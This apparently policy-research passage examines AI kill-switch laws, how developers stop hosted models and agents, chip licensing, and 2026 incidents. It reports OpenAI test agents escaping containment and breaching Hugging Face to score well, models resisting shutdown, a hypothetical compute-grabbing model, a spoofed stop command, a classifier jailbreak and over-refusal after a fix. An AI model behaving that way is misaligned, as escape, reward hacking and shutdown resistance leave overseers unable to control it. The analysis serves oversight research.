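The best-documented explanation for California is that lawmakers chose disclosure as a first step. The experts recommended it, the committee's staff said that SB 53 sought to carry out the experts' recommendations, and Wiener describes the drafting the same way. But the experts also wanted third-party assessment, and the legislature removed the audits to satisfy opponents. The explanation also does not account for New York, where Bores had left out the kill switch before the experts reported and the legislature voted for a ban on dangerous releases that went well beyond disclosure.

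The committee's staff gave direct evidence that industry pressure narrowed SB 53, but the pressure's effect on the two omissions is less direct. The California legislature had passed SB 1047 with both provisions, and New York's had passed the release ban. In both states the stronger duties were lost once the bill reached the governor, so a sponsor who wanted a law had to guess what the governor would accept. According to Transformer's article, Newsom "buckled under industry pressure" in 2024. He did not admit to that, but public opinion doesn't explain his veto of SB 1047, which 65 per cent of Californians favoured in an AI Policy Institute poll reported by Communications of the ACM. Wiener's remark that liability didn't fly fits the industry-pressure explanation well, but it is weaker evidence about the kill switch.

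The threat of federal preemption came too late to explain either omission. *AISN #57*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter on the bill, reported that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation when the New York legislature voted in June 2025. By then Bores's draft had lacked a kill switch for months, and Wiener had already built SB 53 around the less controversial parts of its predecessor. The Senate later rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to one. Trump's order came after California had enacted SB 53. It may have given Hochul more leverage to negotiate away the release ban, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

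Concern for open-weight models was probably the biggest reason sponsors found the kill switch unattractive. It was the main objection to that provision, came from respected academics and Democrats as well as companies, and had already led Wiener to amend SB 1047. But it doesn't explain why the sponsors left out even a limited version. The final text of SB 1047 covered only models under the developer's control, as did the July 2025 disclosure rule. Bores and Wiener may have concluded that a provision so widely misunderstood would lose them too much support to be worth including. Protecting start-ups is a weaker explanation, since the revenue and spending thresholds already excluded nearly all of them.

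Technical doubt is the explanation with the least support. Lofgren thought that safety science was too immature for mandates, and Newsom asked for more evidence, but neither argued that a developer could not switch off a model running on its own machines. In 2025, an Assembly committee's staff evidently thought the ability to do this was worth disclosing. The same committee had raised more specific doubts in June 2024 about where to set a fine-tuning threshold, but it did not repeat them in its 2025 account of why SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047.

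### Did anyone argue about fine-tuning separately?

In 2024, the argument was about how heavily a company had to modify a model before it should take on a developer's duties. Legislators kept adjusting that threshold but accepted that there should be one.

That question largely stopped mattering in California in 2025. Under SB 1047, anyone who heavily modified a model was liable through the duties that every developer owed. When Wiener gave up the duty of reasonable care for developers in general, post-training liability disappeared with the rest of the liability regime. Neither of the committee's 2025 analyses discusses its loss.

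In a September 2025 letter, the trade groups noted that other companies routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. They asked the legislature to make clear that the original developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. This would have protected the original developer without placing any duty on the modifier.

A small change in the definition of a frontier model supports the same conclusion. The July amendments counted the computing power used in the original training and in "any subsequent fine-tuning", without specifying who did the fine-tuning. The enacted law counts later training only if the developer does it.

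New York's legislators had a clearer choice, because their bill still imposed a substantive duty, a ban on unreasonably risky releases. They could have applied it to companies that heavily modified existing models, as SB 1047 would have done with its duty of care. Instead, according to *AISN #57*, the bill covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent at least $100 million in total on such training, and anyone who later bought full intellectual-property rights to the model. A company that spent $20 million fine-tuning somebody else's model would normally have fallen outside the bill.

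The drafters had considered at least one kind of derived model. According to the definitions summarised by the law firm Willkie (2025), the bill applied a $5 million computing threshold to models made by distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. Such a model could count as a frontier model, but its maker owed duties only if it also met the $100 million spending test. New York's sponsors therefore set thresholds that excluded most modifiers, and Calvin's general remark about answering earlier criticisms is the closest anyone involved in the drafting has come to explaining why.

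## What does it take to stop a model that is already running?

A developer can quickly stop a model from answering requests on machines the developer controls. But other companies may be running copies, and an agent (an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf) may already have placed orders or changed records, which a shutdown does not reverse. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies a developer controlled, so its effect would have depended on where the copies were and what they had already done.

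### What "off" means for a hosted model

The developer of a popular hosted model runs copies of the same weights on many groups of chips at once, often in several data centres. When a customer sends a request, software called a gateway checks the customer's account and passes the request to a group of chips with spare capacity. The customer's next request may go to a data centre in a different city.

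To switch the model off, the developer first sets the gateway to refuse new requests and decides whether to let answers in progress finish. It then shuts down the running copies of the model, along with any software that automatically replaces copies that fail. The developer has to separately stop any use by its own staff that bypasses the public gateway, and any training run that is still changing the weights.

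After a developer shuts a model down, the weights are still in storage, and the developer can start it again. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between taking a model off the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, and decommissioning it, which can include deleting its data or physically destroying equipment. A developer can easily reverse a market withdrawal, but deletion is much harder to reverse and could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

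A developer may be unable to shut down some copies of its model itself, even if it has never published the weights. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to the AWS documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon runs and the provider cannot access. Amazon would therefore have to shut those copies down. A contract could require it to do so on request, but the developer would still rely on Amazon to act quickly.

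A developer can have even less control over a copy used by the military. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its models, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* specifies that this claim was about classified networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But the claim is plausible, since a developer can't send commands to a network that is cut off from the outside.

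### Six places to stop an agent

An agent consists of a model and a program that runs it. The model only produces output, such as a request to place an order. The program, which is ordinary software, holds the passwords and digital keys for the user's accounts and carries out the request. The two often run on different companies' servers.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, identifies six places where someone could intervene.

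| Where to stop | Who usually controls it | What a stop achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | No new output | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program stops | The model, for its other users |
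| The servers running the model | The developer | The model stops answering requests | The program, with instructions already issued |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | No access to the processors | Chips that data centres already have |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | The local equipment stops | Effects on other systems |

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to restock its warehouses, and the agent mistakes boxes for pallets. By the time a manager notices, the agent has placed 40 orders with suppliers and changed 300 stock records. Six more orders are queued.

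The manager could call the developer and ask it to stop the model from producing any more output for this account. The agent could then generate no new orders, but the six in the queue would still go through, because the program has already sent them and no longer needs the model.

The wholesaler can cut the tool connections itself by revoking the agent's password for the ordering system. The program may retry after the error, or the agent may switch to emailing the suppliers, so the wholesaler has to identify and close every account the agent can use. Shutting down the server that runs the program would block all these routes at once, but only until the program starts again on another machine. Many companies set up their software to do this automatically after a failure.

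Shutting down the servers that run the model would cut off every customer they serve. The wholesaler's program would keep running and could finish any steps it had already received. If the wholesaler had set up the program to switch to a second company's model when the first was unavailable, the program might carry on much as before. Perez lists the developer as the usual controller of these servers, but Amazon would control them for a model on Bedrock.

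There is little anyone can do through the chips. Government export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but they can't switch off a chip that is already in use. Cutting the power stops the equipment, but the program and the model may be in different data centres, so the wholesaler would have to find the right one. A power cut would also interrupt service for unrelated customers and could destroy the logs that show which stock records the agent changed.

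Stopping the model in any of these ways doesn't cancel the 40 orders or correct the 300 records. The wholesaler has to contact each supplier and restore the records, and in the meantime its staff may make decisions based on the wrong figures.

Perez adds that an OpenAI incident in July 2026 revealed a place to intervene beyond the six listed, the channel a group of agents used to communicate.

### Carrying out the stop

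The order of the steps can matter as much as which steps are chosen. Perez compares the problem to closing a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the very release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators follow a set sequence. The numbering of the six places does not give such a sequence. It would make sense for the wholesaler to revoke the passwords first, since this limits further harm without destroying anything. It could then save the logs, stop the program and deal with the queued orders one by one.

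If stopping a model requires several companies to act, it also depends on their willingness to cooperate. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Containing it depended on voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

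Everyone involved needs to know that a stop command is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Perez cautions that the scenarios were artificial and do not show how common this behaviour is. Telling a model to stop is therefore unreliable. Revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection works on the program regardless of what the model outputs, provided the agent can't change those controls itself.

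### Measures short of a full shutdown

The wholesaler's problem doesn't justify switching off a model that thousands of other companies use. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues made an early case for more limited measures. They argued that developers should prepare a range of "deployment corrections" for dangers that emerge after release, and combine them to suit the problem. The table gives the main options and a weakness of each.

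| Measure | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a use | Filters certain outputs or bans certain applications | The developer has to recognise the use |
| Limiting a user group | Bars some users, or admits only those on an approved list | The developer has to know who its users are |
| Slowing | Caps the number of requests, tool calls or users | Harm continues at a lower rate |
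| Reducing abilities | Removes tools, limits autonomy or shortens the text the model can process | Products that need the feature may break |
| Rolling back | Moves customers to an older version | The older version may have the same fault |
| Full withdrawal | Takes the model off the market | Every customer loses it |

Slowing a model down gives people more time to notice a problem and step in. A limit of ten orders an hour would have spread the wholesaler's 40 orders over four hours and given the manager a better chance of noticing early, though each order would still have been wrong.

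A developer can restrict a group of users only to the extent that it can identify them. It may know which company pays for access but not who uses that company's product. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so in June 2026 it withdrew two models from everyone.

O'Brien and colleagues use hypothetical cases to show how a developer might choose a response. In one, a developer raises its hourly limit on requests, and agents built on its model then run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers keep finding ways around a model's filters, and it gives out dangerous biological information. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but withdraws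 it completely because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. In a third, a model hacks into other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The developer shuts the model down and checks whether an older version could do the same before rolling back to it.

Some measures have to work automatically. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen can't wait for a person's approval, because the user would already have the text. O'Brien and colleagues also point to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. But false alarms can trigger automatic shutdowns, so the researchers suggest using mild measures readily and requiring much stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

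A full shutdown can itself cause serious harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and these customers agree in advance on a fallback, which could be an older model, conventional software or human staff. Contracts that promise a minimum level of service would need an exception for emergencies, or the developer might face pressure to restore a dangerous model. These preparations matter more as customers come to rely on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses could depend on either.

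### Why downloaded weights are out of reach

All of these measures work only if the developer, or a company willing to act for it, controls access to the model. Once someone has downloaded open weights, the developer has no account to close and no gateway that requests must pass through. It can remove the weights from its website, but this doesn't affect existing copies, and anyone who has one can make more.

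A developer could write software that checks for permission before running the model, but a user can load the weights into software without that check. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their proposals, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. The same problem arises when someone steals or leaks a closed model.

The six places to intervene still exist for a downloaded copy, but people other than the developer control them. If the copy runs on rented machines, the cloud provider can switch those machines off. O'Brien and colleagues note that most AI models, particularly those in large-scale use, run on cloud providers' clusters. They compare this kind of shutdown to taking an illegal website's server offline when nobody knows who owns the site. But someone first has to trace the harm to the right provider and customer, and shutting down one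 copy does not affect the others. Neither the developer nor a cloud provider can switch off a copy that runs on the user's own hardware.

### What licences built into chips could add

One proposal for stopping machines in uncooperative hands is to build chips that shut down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that this design is necessary because an "off" signal can't be reliably sent to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

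The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and follows the same procedure:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and its function does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
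3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again. It is 128 bits long, which gives about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so a repeat is extremely unlikely. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it from the chip. To use the chip without permission, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors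 in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

This could stop large numbers of stolen or smuggled chips, or a data centre whose operator refused an order. It would be much less useful in a sudden emergency. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. A chip could therefore keep running for days after the authoriser decided to stop it, and the wholesaler's suppliers might have delivered the pallets by then.

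The licences would also apply to whole chips, so refusing one would stop every model and customer using that chip. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work. He doesn't settle who the authoriser should be, but suggests national regulators or countries that are party to an international agreement. Whoever held the keys would have great power over the world's computing. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again. Petrie proposes backing up the keys and requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use them.

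Some plans to stop AI development as a whole also include chip controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development internationally. Such a system would have to cover many developers and countries, whereas a kill-switch mandate like SB 1047's applies to one company's models at a time.

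None of this would affect the chips already in use. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips in data centres takes even longer. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that could be introduced sooner because it would use the security features of existing chips, but physical tampering could defeat it more easily. The embedded design could eventually limit what people do with open weights on large clusters of new chips, but its stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and running a downloaded model can take far fewer.

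## What happened when AI systems were stopped, or were not?

In June and July 2026, two developers had to stop frontier models at short notice. Anthropic withdrew two after an order from the US government, and OpenAI shut one down after discovering that agents built on it had broken into another company's systems. Perez examined 1,400 earlier incidents to see how often anyone stopped a harmful AI system, and what was missing when nobody did.

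### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and repair security holes. Fable 5 went to the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) diverted questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

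Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, the day before the government acted.

The 90-minute deadline often mentioned in news reports came in a phone call, before there was a written order. According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, demanded that both models come down within 90 minutes, and cited a national security threat without giving details. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Both models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. The formal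 directive, which threatened civil and criminal penalties, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore withdrew a widely used hosted model less than five hours after receiving a written order, but nobody knows whether it could have done so in 90 minutes.

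The directive required Anthropic to get government approval before giving access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was, but it did not order a shutdown. Under the "deemed export" standard, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could therefore comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether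 they needed controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers.

### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic complied but argued that the jailbreak did not justify a recall. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. It also said that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

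Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of those tests, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, since the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously, and said the company could have avoided the order by pausing access or moving to fix the flaw.

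The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). That would be a better reason for restricting foreign access than a jailbreak that anyone could use, but the government published neither its evidence nor the directive.

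The legal basis was also unclear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly where users only send requests to a model on the developer's servers. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government vetting of new models. Perez notes that it did not specify who could halt a deployment and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

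OpenAI also delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 that month, under protest, after the administration requested it without issuing an order. According to Perez, the government's leverage in that case came from voluntary testing agreements.

### The return, and the cost to users

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly 19 days.

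Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that some users complained that the model refused to answer basic biology questions. The stop therefore continued to disadvantage users after it ended, because the model that returned was more restricted.

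Evidence of how much the shutdown disrupted users is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that developers' automated work froze mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. However, Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could still use the models they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would probably be much more disruptive.

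In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic lists the June restrictions as a business risk and warns that similar action could recur. A Reuters report on the prospectus, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), quotes the company's warning of "significant reputational harm" but gives no figure for losses from the shutdown.

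### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The government played no part in the decision to stop in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off and the agents confined to an isolated test environment. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently looking for ways to score well on the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

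The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to one of the cybersecurity tests. The on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
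| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
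| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one further version that it had missed |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did this largely with its own AI. It recognised the intruder as an autonomous agent but could not tell whose it was. By then the agents had been inside its systems for about two and a half days.

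OpenAI took another week to find the source. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

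Hugging Face's defences had stopped only the agents at Hugging Face. Six days later, on 19 July, other agents were still gaining new privileges inside OpenAI's systems. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it did not yet know how serious the problem was.

### Would a kill switch have helped?

Before 20 July, an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known where to send the order. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it could not name a culprit. OpenAI began shutting things down the day it found out. An order could at most have sped up the last nine days. A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would create a power of this kind, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) put it in the context of both the intrusion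 and the Anthropic restrictions.

A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would have applied earlier if, like SB 1047's, it covered unreleased models. But OpenAI could already stop its tests. On 27 June its staff knew that a test was causing the suspicious activity and chose to let the test continue. In early July they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted testing within two days. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

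Written conditions for stopping, like those in SB 1047's safety protocols, might have made more difference than the kill switch. A protocol that required a halt whenever agents interfered with the systems confining them would have stopped the tests by 5 July, before any agent reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI might not have thought to include that condition.

The incident does give a kill-switch mandate some support. After finding the link, OpenAI took five days to stop all training and use of the research model, and four more to find a version it had overlooked. It controlled all the systems involved. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, because OpenAI first stopped the tests and then widened the shutdown as it learned more. But a developer can't shut down a copy it has lost track of, and a legal duty to be able to stop every copy promptly would have given OpenAI a reason to keep a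 complete list.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

These are two unusual cases involving large, well-staffed companies. Perez looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version, which predates both of the summer's episodes, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding questions and kept the other 1,400 for the study.

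Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system (if anything had), and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed these questions before the classification began. Perez set the rules for settling disagreements after a preview of 200 incidents, but registered them before applying them to the whole set, which limited how far they could be adjusted to suit the results.

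AI was incidental in 187 cases, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The 972 include a fatal crash in 2016 involving a Tesla on Autopilot, because nothing interrupted the car before it hit a lorry.

The 241 stops break down as follows:

- 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay;
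- 58 were orders from government agencies, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019;
- 41 were court orders;
- 34 came from a platform or cloud provider cutting off a system;
- 32 were technical cut-offs built into the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Perez asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped. In 340, someone could have stopped it and did not. In 506, the means to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them. In the remaining 126, a stop was possible in principle but required technology that someone would have had to build. COMPAS, the risk-scoring software that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions, is an example of missing authority. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of deciding whether to do so.

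The balance changes sharply with the type of harm and with how independently the system acted.

| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only produces outputs | 467 | 71 | 87% |
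| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

For agentic systems, then, the usual gap was technical. This is only weak support for a kill-switch mandate, because "agentic" here includes any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 30 agentic cases with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about frontier agents. The Tesla could not recognise a hazard and brake in time, which is a different problem from switching off a model in a data centre.

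Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for systems that only produce outputs. Resistance to being stopped was very rare. Perez found two examples, a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### How far to trust the count

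The database contains only reported incidents in which something went wrong. If an engineer notices a fault and shuts a system down before it hurts anyone, the event will probably never be recorded there. The true rate of successful stops is therefore likely to be higher than 20 per cent, though nobody can say by how much.

The two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Agreement did not guarantee that an answer was right. Perez chose 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the answers in five.

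The finding about missing authority is the least secure. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap, and Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on one convention. Perez counted harm from AI-generated material spread through online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal duty on platforms and a cross-border remedy. But the study also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen such material in advance, and someone who gave that more weight would call many of these gaps technical. If 190 of the 506 cases were reclassified from legal to technical, the two groups would be equal.

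The harms from deepfakes and sentencing software are also very different from the critical harms that SB 1047 addressed. The study is good evidence that when AI systems have been stopped in practice, it has rarely been by a built-in switch, but it is weaker evidence about what would stop a frontier model in an emergency.

### Capacity and authority

A narrow kill-switch mandate would have changed little in June 2026, because Anthropic could already withdraw its models in an evening. It could not block some users without affecting the rest. In July the mandate might have shortened OpenAI's search for remaining copies, but it would not have made the staff on duty in June see the danger. Their decision resembles the 340 incidents that Perez coded as cases where a stop was available and nobody used it.

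The government stopped Fable 5 without a clear legal power to do so, which meant it could act without publishing its reasons or setting out what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. In most of Perez's incidents, by contrast, nobody with authority acts at all. A statute on shutdown orders could address both problems, provided it also specified how an order ends.

Neither episode involved a developer that refused a formal order to stop a dangerous model, or one that tried to stop a model and could not. A mandate would matter most in those situations, and there is still almost no direct evidence about them.

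## Which laws and bills do require a shutdown capability?

None of the laws Perez surveyed expressly requires the developer of a frontier model to be able to shut it down. The European Union comes closest by requiring a stop button on certain high-risk products, some of which run on frontier models. Korea, Vietnam and China let officials order some AI systems or services to stop. In the United States, a kill-switch mandate has only been proposed, mainly in a House bill introduced in July 2026 and in recommendations California's government published in November.

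Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop provisions in seven. To count, a text had to let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require developers to build in a way to halt. The ratio means little by itself, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which have no legal force. What the seven can stop matters more. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of Korea's two laws apply to an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service, a flow of content or one customer's use.

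### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, policing and running critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must build it so that the person assigned to oversee it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

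Suppose a software company builds a loan-scoring system on a frontier model and sells it to a bank. The software company must supply the stop button and explain it in the instructions. A bank employee can press it, and the bank must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Pressing the button stops the scoring at that bank, but the frontier model keeps running for everyone else. The model's developer has no duty under Article 14 unless it also provides a high-risk system.

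No public authority controls the stop button. National regulators can, however, make a provider withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and under the Act a recall can mean disabling the system for customers. Regulators can set a short deadline, but the Act allows up to 15 working days, which is too long for an emergency.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. A loan-scoring system is probably safe once it stops producing scores. The wholesaler's ordering agent is a harder case because stopping it leaves its mistaken orders in place. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, so some providers may not have to build a stop button yet.

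For the models themselves, the Act relies on withdrawal from the market. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is close to an order. Perez found no other binding stop provision that applies to general-purpose models. But the power concerns the European market, so a provider could comply and still run the model for customers elsewhere or for its own staff. The Act also doesn't require the provider to build any particular mechanism in advance.

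The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks (roughly, risks of very large harm across the EU) are not acceptable. The Code counts losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" among these risks. This commitment is the nearest any European text comes to requiring a kill switch for frontier models, but each signatory decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable.

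### Korea, Vietnam, China and one Californian law

The table summarises the other six laws with binding provisions.

| Law | Who must or may stop it | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require a shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The technology or service |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT may order a company to end a violation | After an investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The violation, which may mean ending the service |
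| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident | The system |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; for suspension, refusal to correct or serious circumstances | The content or service |
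| China, Provisional Measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators may order them to stop | A major security threat; for orders, refusal to correct or serious circumstances | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has altered the system so that it can't label its output as AI-made | That customer's use |

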